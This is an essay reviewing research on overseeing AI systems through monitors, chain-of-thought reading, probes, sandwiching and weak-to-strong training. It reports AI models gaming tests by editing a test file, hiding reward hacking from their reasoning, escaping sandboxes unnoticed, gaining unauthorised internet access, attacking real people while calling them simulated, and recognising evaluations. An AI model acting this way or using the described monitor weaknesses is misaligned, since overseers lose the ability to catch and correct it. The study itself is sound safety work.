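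The rounds don't have to be fully independent, however. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multiplication gives a valid upper limit as long as the chance of a false pass stays below the stated figure in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The blind spot breaks this condition because a false claim that has already passed nine checks is almost certainly one that fools every check. Freivalds checks meet the condition because the verifier draws a new random column each time, which the prover can't know in advance.

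A conversation can also break the condition, because the model's answers influence what the person asks next. A model defending a false claim could steer her towards the parts that are sound. Zhang and colleagues address this by mixing in random checks at a rate fixed beforehand. If the person follows her own suspicions in half the rounds and runs a Freivalds check in the other half, chosen at random, a false claim passes a round at most 75% of the time, even if her own questions never catch anything. Assuming she makes no mistakes, she then needs 11 rounds instead of five to bring the chance of a false claim passing every round below 5%.

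So far the protocol has little experimental support. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model as the verifier, in place of a person, on difficult science and general knowledge questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. Breaking an argument into small steps helps only if people can judge the steps. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

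### Work that has no checker

For much of what people want AI to do, such as writing research plans, nobody has a test with a known chance of catching a bad answer. AI safety research is the case that matters most to the dispute between Wentworth and Christiano. Suppose researchers show several models 100 pairs of safety research proposals and ask which proposal in each pair is better. In this invented example, the best model agrees with a panel of experts on 60 pairs, and other experts agree with the panel on 75.

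Coin flips would match the panel's choices on 50 pairs on average, and on between 40 and 60 pairs about 95% of the time. The best model's score is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, especially because it is the highest of several. If a newer model then matched the panel on only 50 pairs, the sample would probably be too small to show that it was a worse judge.

The panel's verdicts would also be open to doubt. If other experts agree with them only three times in four, they are partly a matter of opinion, and a model that disagrees may occasionally be right. People who disagree about a proof can write it out in Lean and find the faulty step. A research proposal is more like one of Wei's examples of something hard to verify, a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test for whether it benefits people.

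## Detection: noticing misbehaviour by a stronger system

Detection often requires less of an overseer than verification does, because she has to recognise a violation but doesn't have to judge the work. An engineer who can't tell whether a research plan is any good may still notice that the agent copied a password file while writing it. Similarly, a monitor should flag a coding agent that reads a colleague's private email, even if the agent then delivers excellent code. If the agent breaks no rule but writes useless code, the monitor can leave that problem to someone else.

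Watching an agent's actions works best when the rules are simple, such as a list of files the agent may open. It stops working when the violation is inside the work itself, such as a backdoor in code. To find one, a monitor usually has to understand what the code does, which is verification again. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) therefore think that watching actions alone gives basic protection where harmful actions are plainly incriminating, but isn't enough by itself.

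### A few bad actions among a million

As bad actions become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. For example, a monitor might flag 90% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. If it watches a million actions and 100 of them are bad, it catches 90 and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

A monitor that caught every bad action would catch only ten more and would still raise the 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one good action in 11,000. It is easier to add a second monitor that reviews only the flagged actions. If it has the same two rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, 81 bad actions and about 100 good ones remain flagged. A person could read those in a day or two, but the second monitor would miss nine bad actions that the first one caught.

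Anthropic ran a two-stage search of this kind on a much larger scale. In four incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

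Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence about the catch rate, because a search that caught each such incident with probability 0.8 would still find all four 41% of the time. A monitor also can't flag a transcript it isn't given, however intelligent it is. Anthropic's original scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

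### When the agent improves

In January 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how a monitor's success depends on its own abilities and those of the agent it watches. Each agent received an ordinary software task and a second task to complete without attracting attention. The monitor, which knew only about the ordinary task, read a record of the agent's work and estimated the probability that something was wrong. METR set the cut-off so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

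METR compared the models by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Models with longer time horizons were better at monitoring and at completing the second task unnoticed. When monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the agent's and the monitor's time horizons helped predict how often the agent escaped detection. A monitor that stays the same will therefore probably catch less as agents improve, so a fixed threshold of general ability isn't enough for this kind of monitoring.

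The evidence is preliminary. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to avoid detection. Most of the agents behaved very suspiciously, so it is hard to say how well the monitors would do against a more careful agent.

METR also read the monitors' explanations. The weakest monitors overlooked the extra activity, while others often described it accurately but judged it harmless. GPT-4o, for instance, noticed an agent running a program that looks for security weaknesses, and reasoned that this might be part of the assigned task. Even some of the strongest monitors excused odd behaviour that METR thought a person would have questioned. These monitors understood what had happened but misjudged whether it was suspicious. Instructions or training might correct that without making them more intelligent in general.

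### Training a model to be suspicious

Researchers have begun to train models specifically as monitors. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026), Sinha and colleagues trained openly available models, from a small one with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the very large Kimi K2.6. They used 8,688 records of agents at work, half of them benign. A teacher model read each record alongside a written description of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users don't share. It then wrote an explanation ending in a score from 0 to 10, and the monitors learned to reproduce both.

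The score for these monitors summarises their catch rates at every false positive rate up to 20%, which is a high limit when misbehaviour is rare. In the million-action example, a false positive rate of 1% produced 10,000 false alarms, yet rates of 1% or less make up only a twentieth of the range. Two monitors could therefore have similar overall scores even though one catches far more misbehaviour at the false positive rates a company could use in practice.

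General ability also seems to matter for detection. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), open-source models missed misbehaviour more often than proprietary models did. The researchers then built 153,581 training examples and trained a four-billion-parameter model on them as a monitor. Such examples cover kinds of misbehaviour that people have already thought of, but a stronger system may do something new. A fair test of whether detection is a separate skill would therefore compare a small trained monitor with a larger model without that training, on kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training set.

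### Reading the agent's reasoning

An overseer can also have information that the agent's other observers lack. The company that runs an AI system can usually read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If a coding agent writes that it can't make a test pass and will loosen the test instead, an engineer can see the problem without understanding the algorithm. In the informed oversight problem, an overseer fails because it doesn't know how the system arrived at its output. Access to the reasoning may supply that knowledge, and the overseer has this access because of its position, not its intelligence.

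In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that monitors did better in practical settings when they could read an agent's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions. A weak monitor of a strong agent also improved when it could spend more computing power on each case. With access to the agent's reasoning, it started from a higher level and gained more from each increase. So a weak monitor can make up part of the gap with computing power and access to reasoning, though not necessarily enough of it.

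Some systems are also easier to monitor than others. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length could be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but it cost more to run. The monitor also did better when someone asked the agent follow-up questions and let the monitor read the agent's reasoning about them. A company that can't get a smarter monitor may still be able to choose a system that is easier to monitor.

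To score a monitor, Guan and colleagues use

true positive rate × true negative rate

where the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0, or zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The monitor from the million-action example scores 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891. A monitor that catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has the same score, but it would raise about 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The score is useful for comparing models, but a company also has to know how rare the misbehaviour is before it can choose between two monitors.

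### Three kinds of test, and their weaknesses

Guan and colleagues built three kinds of test, some of which OpenAI has released. Researchers who tried the released tests called the paper valuable in a published critique but found problems with all three kinds.

*Intervention* tests change the question slightly and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, the researchers add a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer B. Suppose the model chooses B 30% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then accounts for at least half of the B answers, but nobody knows which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks for its true positive rate if it reports the hint's influence in any half of them. If the hint raised B only from 30% to 31%, reporting it in one of every 31 B answers would be enough.

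To avoid such easy marks, the researchers discard questions on which the hint has too little effect. When the critics ran this procedure on three DeepSeek models, only 3% to 5% of 500 mathematics questions remained on average. About a fifth remained from a set of 90 competition questions. The remaining questions differed between models, which makes it hard to say that one model is easier to monitor than another.

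*Process* tests use problems with few routes to the answer. In one, the model starts from 22, halves even numbers, triples odd numbers and adds 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. A complete calculation must include 11, 34 and 17, so the monitor looks for those numbers in the reasoning. The test can measure only the true positive rate, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model tried the expected route. On harder problems, a model that finds a new solution may appear to have hidden its reasoning. The critics also doubt that writing out every step of a calculation is closely related to revealing misconduct.

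They consider the third kind, *outcome-property* tests, the most useful, because these contain an act that the monitor should catch. One set has limits on program length or running time that are meant to be impossible to meet, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. But some of the limits could be met without cheating. The designers had scaled down the length of a reference solution, in one case from 1,317 characters to a limit of 96, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program in 93. A monitor that correctly reports no cheating in such a case is marked as having missed it.

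Other limits were so absurd that the model treated them as typing errors. When told to write a 20-character program, it changed the limit in the test file and then solved the problem in a reasonable length. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating but didn't think it was clear-cut. In their trial, the model passed all the tests in only 24 of 250 runs with the standard length limit and 24 of 125 with the standard time limit. With so few passing runs, a few wrong labels could noticeably change a monitor's score.

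Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem for measuring how well monitors do overall than for measuring whether the same monitor improves with more computing power, because it is scored against the same labels each time. But the critique is a good reason not to treat a high score on the full set of tests as the rate at which a monitor catches serious misbehaviour.

### How an overseer can lose sight of the reasoning

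The engineer's advantage over the coding agent can disappear even if her own abilities don't change. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

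In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from a run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on open admissions could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

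A model may also need to write less as it becomes more capable. Monitors can learn a lot from written reasoning partly because a model has to work through a hard problem in text if it can't solve it internally. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. If a system can do more of its planning internally, even a very intelligent monitor will have less to find in its written reasoning.

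In the same tests, recent models were better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

How well a monitor works when it can read only actions depends heavily on the environment. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore help a weak monitor by stopping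 some attempts and making the rest easier to notice.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes, partly from these results, that many of the properties that make systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Loss of Oversight* had warned of this in May. It lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate, including new designs in which models store memories as numbers instead of text.

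### Looking inside the model

If a system stops writing down what it is doing, its developer can still inspect the computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns words into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, before it produces words again. One simple tool for reading them is a *linear probe*, which calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where each h is one of the model's activations and each w is a fixed weight. Researchers choose the weights by comparing examples in which the model does and doesn't do the thing they want to detect, and the probe raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. A probe can't hold a conversation, let alone outperform the model it watches. It works, when it does, because it has access to numbers that nobody outside the company can see.

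Taylor and colleagues reported in May that simple probes were starting to be used in production, but that more advanced methods were still experimental and too immature for most safety-critical purposes. By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had moved away from its long-standing aim of explaining neural networks completely, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because it fears that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch less and less misbehaviour.

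Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Better engineering might not remove a second limit, which is that training a probe for deception requires cases in which the model is already known to have been deceptive. An overseer with access to a model's internal activity therefore still needs some independent way to find out what that activity means.

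Access to a model's written reasoning and activations may also not last. Sinha and colleagues gave their monitors neither, and *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* also withholds both because they could become unreliable in future models. A company that depends on either one needs to check regularly that it still reveals known cases of misbehaviour.

### When the system suspects a test

Those checks, like most audits, take place in tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's trials, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. A judge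 model rated the evidence from 1 to 10, and 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The tools therefore give an auditor information that the model's words may not. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audit is too reassuring if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and may be too alarming if the model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real. An auditor who knows only that awareness affected some choice in 43% of transcripts can't correct for either error.

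A model that takes more risks because its situation seems unreal can cause real harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

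A monitor that took the written reasoning at face value would have concluded that the system believed it was harming nobody. Even with access to the reasoning, the monitor had to judge whether the stated grounds supported that belief to catch the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

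## Domain knowledge: supervising a system that knows more

An overseer who can read a model's chain of thought may still be unable to judge it. If the model is working out a drug dose, someone with no medical training can't tell whether the reasoning is sound, and reading more of it won't help. Studying medicine would help, but a single model gives advice on more subjects than anyone can study. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get reliable work from a model with expertise its overseers lack.

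### Why sandwiching keeps the experts out

Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard test of such methods, sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It was trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. A Go program can learn from whether it won, but health advice has no such automatic score. People have to judge it, and most of them know less medicine than the model's training text contained.

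In sandwiching, the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. In one of Cotra's examples, researchers train a coding model with feedback from expert engineers, then try to match its performance using only people who can't code. In another, people who are fluent in English but barely know French supervise a translation model. The method succeeds if the non-experts get the model to perform as well as it does under expert supervision. Cotra expected them to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way to divide a problem among many people.

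In the discussion under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts, and any data from them, should be kept entirely out of training. Sandwiching is practice for when AI systems know more than every expert. A method that needs occasional hints from a doctor would fail on questions no doctor can answer.

In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model is reliable, and the experts then return to check whether it is. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers find out before anyone has relied on the model. They can then change the method and try again, until non-experts succeed at the first attempt.

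### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in simplified form. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, although reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. The time limit made them non-experts on the story, while the model had the whole text.

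Ten people took part, five on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 alone. The researchers left out one person from each group who had done better alone than the model did, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining eight.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
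| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person and the model together did about ten percentage points better than the model alone, even though the person usually knew less. Participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some started a new conversation for each answer option and asked whether it was true, to check for contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. None of these techniques requires much knowledge of the subject.

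The experiment made the overseers' job easier than usual. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which techniques worked. The model they faced was trained to be helpful and had no reason to defend a wrong answer. Many of its mistakes were slips, which can be exposed by restarting the conversation. A model that was trying to mislead could give the same false answer every time. Debates before non-expert judges are a harder test in this respect, because one side may have to argue for a wrong answer.

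Even this helpful model made people too confident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because the participants knew too little to challenge them.

### From exam questions to software requirements

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to a job that people now give to AI every day. The model has to turn a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a full requirements document, covering everything from how users sign in to how pages look on a phone. A user without technical training has preferences about many of these things but wouldn't think to list them.

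The researchers' system divides the project into a tree of topics and asks the user about one topic at a time. The user picks or ranks options, or answers that they don't care or don't know, and later questions depend on these answers. The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that appear in the finished document.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
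|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation for two of the three models, so talking to a model doesn't always make someone a better overseer. The headline 54% improvement is for Gemini, and compares structured questions with ordinary conversation. Compared with no conversation, structured questions gave a relative gain of about 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude.

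Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user in all 37 cases, and a different model scored the documents. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated users against real ones, but DeepSeek-R1 had a full description of what its user wanted, while real people often haven't decided what they want. The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that someone who already has clear preferences doesn't need to know how to write a specification.

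### Critiques

An overseer can also ask a model to list the faults in a piece of work, and then only has to judge the criticism. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice more flaws in summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

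The overseer's own contribution is clearer if we split the process into two steps:

P(bad work refused) = P(critic names the real fault) × P(overseer recognises it)

Suppose an overseer working alone would notice 30% of serious faults. A critic points out 80% of them, and she recognises 90% of those as real, so she rejects 72% of bad work. The critic also reports a nonexistent fault in 30% of good work. If she believes a quarter of these false reports, she wrongly rejects 7.5% of good work. If she can't tell real faults from false ones and believes every report, she rejects 80% of bad work and 30% of good work, and adds nothing to the critic's judgement.

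A better critic can improve both error rates without any change in the overseer, as OpenAI's code reviewer did once it could see and run all the code. But a critic's help can make an overseer less careful. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which simple explanations made people trust AI systems more than they should and lowered their joint performance. The teams also did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. An overseer who reads the critique first may therefore lose some of the independent judgement she needs to evaluate it.

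### Specialists who each know one field

Sometimes the necessary knowledge exists but no single person has all of it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be quite sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

Suppose an AI system sorts 400 patients into four groups: heart, lung, nerve and digestive disease. For each patient, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask whether the disease belongs to that specialist's field. About 100 answers will be "yes", which identifies the correct group, and the other 300 will be "no", which only rules one group out.

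Among those 300 patients, suppose the system chose the ruled-out group 30 times. It was certainly wrong about those 30, but it would be a mistake to call the other 270 correct. Each patient has three wrong groups, and the specialist rules out one of the three at random. A wrong diagnosis therefore has only a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out. The 30 known errors suggest about 90 errors in total, so the system is right about 210 of the 300 patients, or 70%. For K options, the general formula is

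estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of cases in which the system avoided the ruled-out option. Here q is 0.9, and 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Each "no" carries less information than a full diagnosis, so matching the precision of n full diagnoses takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rulings, where K is the number of options and A is the true accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, 386 rulings are as precise as 100 diagnoses. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 7,100 rulings to match 100 diagnoses. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. In the example, the estimate drops by one percentage point each time a specialist wrongly rules out a group that the system had correctly chosen.

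Yin and colleagues tested the method with rulings generated from known answers rather than made by real specialists. On questions from medical licensing exams, 300 rulings gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the average was 77%, compared with 78% from the key, but the three runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. The estimates were also good enough to guide an automatic search for better AI agents.

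The method is useful for scoring a system but much less so for approving a single diagnosis, because "not heart disease" leaves three possibilities. It also needs someone who knows enough to list options that include the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest debugging as a case where such a list comes naturally, since each engineer can say whether the fault lies in their own component.

### A student that surpasses its teacher

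Sometimes the only available labels come from people who are often wrong. A strong model trained on those labels might learn their mistakes, or it might work out what they were trying to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. A larger model then learned from those labels, errors included. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

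PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image-recognition model that labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger model reached 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was (60.7 − 56.6)/(63.7 − 56.6), or about 58%. A second student was more accurate, reaching 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was only 42% because it could reach 74.9% with correct ones.

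The student can surpass its teacher because it has already learned a lot from its original training data, so the teacher's labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher supervised the largest student. But on chess puzzles, the smallest teachers produced almost no gain, and when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the PGR was usually only about 10%.

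### Which mistakes the student copies

A student tends to copy the mistakes it can predict. Suppose a teacher wrongly labels 300 of 1,000 medical answers. If the errors are scattered at random, most answers of each kind still have the right label, and the student can learn the true pattern. If all 300 errors follow the same wrong rule about children's doses, the student will probably learn that rule.

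Burns and colleagues compared two kinds of labeling error on science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes and ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the labels instead contained the same number of random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

With ordinary teachers, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers. Future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

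Later work clarifies why accuracy alone is a poor guide to a teacher's value. According to Goel and colleagues, a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75% because the two models have different knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and take the hard ones from its own earlier training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that the best choice of teacher depends on the student, because each student filters out some errors and absorbs others. An overseer who makes few mistakes could therefore be a worse teacher than one who makes more, if the student absorbs the first overseer's mistakes and filters out the second's.

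Systematic bias is still a problem. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers whose labels carry biases, such as those tied to demographic groups, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This should help when the student's confidence tracks its accuracy, but a student that has fully absorbed the bias may also be confident in its biased answers.

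### AI agents as researchers

The largest recent gain came from AI agents that looked for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models as teacher and student, and asked them to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, including one that trains the student to write critiques for its teacher, and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

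One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's own answers in those cases. This is one way to keep the strong model from copying the teacher's predictable mistakes.

However, the agents had help that sandwiching forbids. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, which in effect let them consult the expert throughout. The result shows that better methods exist and that agents can find them when they have a reliable score, but people overseeing a system that surpasses every expert wouldn't have one.

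The methods also transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues think the strong model's own preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

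### What the overseer still has to know

In these studies, models and specialists could supply facts, explain terms and search for faults, but the overseer still needed to know the purpose of the work and to recognise a decisive fact when somebody pointed it out.

A commenter on Cotra's essay compares the first kind of knowledge to what a business owner knows when a lawyer drafts their contract. The lawyer knows the law, and the owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve. The commenter expects an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract, and says centuries of practice haven't produced a good solution to this gap in expertise. Part of the difficulty is that people can't ask for a clause they have never heard of. The structured questions in Zhou and colleagues' system help by showing users options they wouldn't have thought of, but when a user answers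 "don't know", the model makes the choice.

Weak teachers in Burns and colleagues' experiments also did worst at conveying what people prefer. Students did much better on the language tasks, most of which had answers they could have learned elsewhere. The researchers don't know what explains the difference, so this is only weak evidence that knowledge of people's preferences is harder to replace than knowledge of facts.

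Bowman and colleagues' two tasks give a hint about the second kind of knowledge. We can apply the PGR formula to the combined votes, with people alone as the starting point and experts as the ceiling. By this measure, the model's help recovered 83% of the gap on the stories but only 50% on the exams. A participant could find a quoted sentence in the story and see whether it answered the question, but on a law or chemistry exam she often had to trust the model for the fact she needed. The tasks differ in other ways, and the expert figure for the exams is a rough estimate, so a fairer test would use the same questions and vary only whether participants can look up the evidence.

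If this is right, the engineer reviewing a coding agent's change needs to know what her company's customers rely on, and enough programming to understand a critic's demonstration that the new code breaks it. She may need to know more as the agent's work becomes more complicated, unless the critic can reduce each fault to a test she can run herself.

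## Speed and volume: overseeing work faster than it can be read

An overseer can understand a subject perfectly and still run out of time. *Reaction speed* is how soon she can respond to an action, which matters most if the action takes effect at once. *Reading volume* is how much work she can get through in a day. *Thinking time* is how long she needs to understand a whole piece of work. Hiring more people increases reading volume, but it doesn't make anyone react faster and helps less when somebody has to understand the whole piece. AI systems already react far faster than people and produce far more work.

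### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the size of the original as 535,496 lines. He merged the Rust version into Bun's main code after 11 days, so the agents translated about 49,000 lines a day under one engineer. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

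AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, based on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, recommends reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suggests that anyone who exceeds 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code. At 400 lines an hour, 49,000 lines take about 122 hours, or a full working day for 15 people.

Fifteen is probably too few. Concentration starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, and *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) recommends reading 200 lines an hour or less, which would double the number to 30. Even at that pace, reviewers found only somewhat more than half of the code defects. The work also didn't arrive evenly. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first complete version in about two days. Keeping up with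 their peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute would have taken 195 people reading at once, each at 400 lines an hour.

Checking the code would still take less labour than writing it by hand. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the port. One person reading 400 lines an hour could get through 535,496 lines in 167 working days, less than a quarter of that labour, though the finished change added about a million lines, which would nearly double the reading. Reviewers fall behind because they now have to keep pace with machines rather than three engineers.

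### How Sumner checked the port

Sumner relied mainly on automated tests. Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so he could run the same ones on the new version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the code only when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any. People had already done the difficult part of this verification when they wrote down what Bun should do in its tests, and a new product would have no such tests to inherit.

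He also had at least two other copies of Claude review each change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that a change would release a block of memory while another component was still using it, although the code compiled and looked plausible. AI reviewers keep up with AI authors because a company can run more of them, just as it can give a monitor more computing power. But they still need to be good at finding faults, and copies of one model may overlook the same ones.

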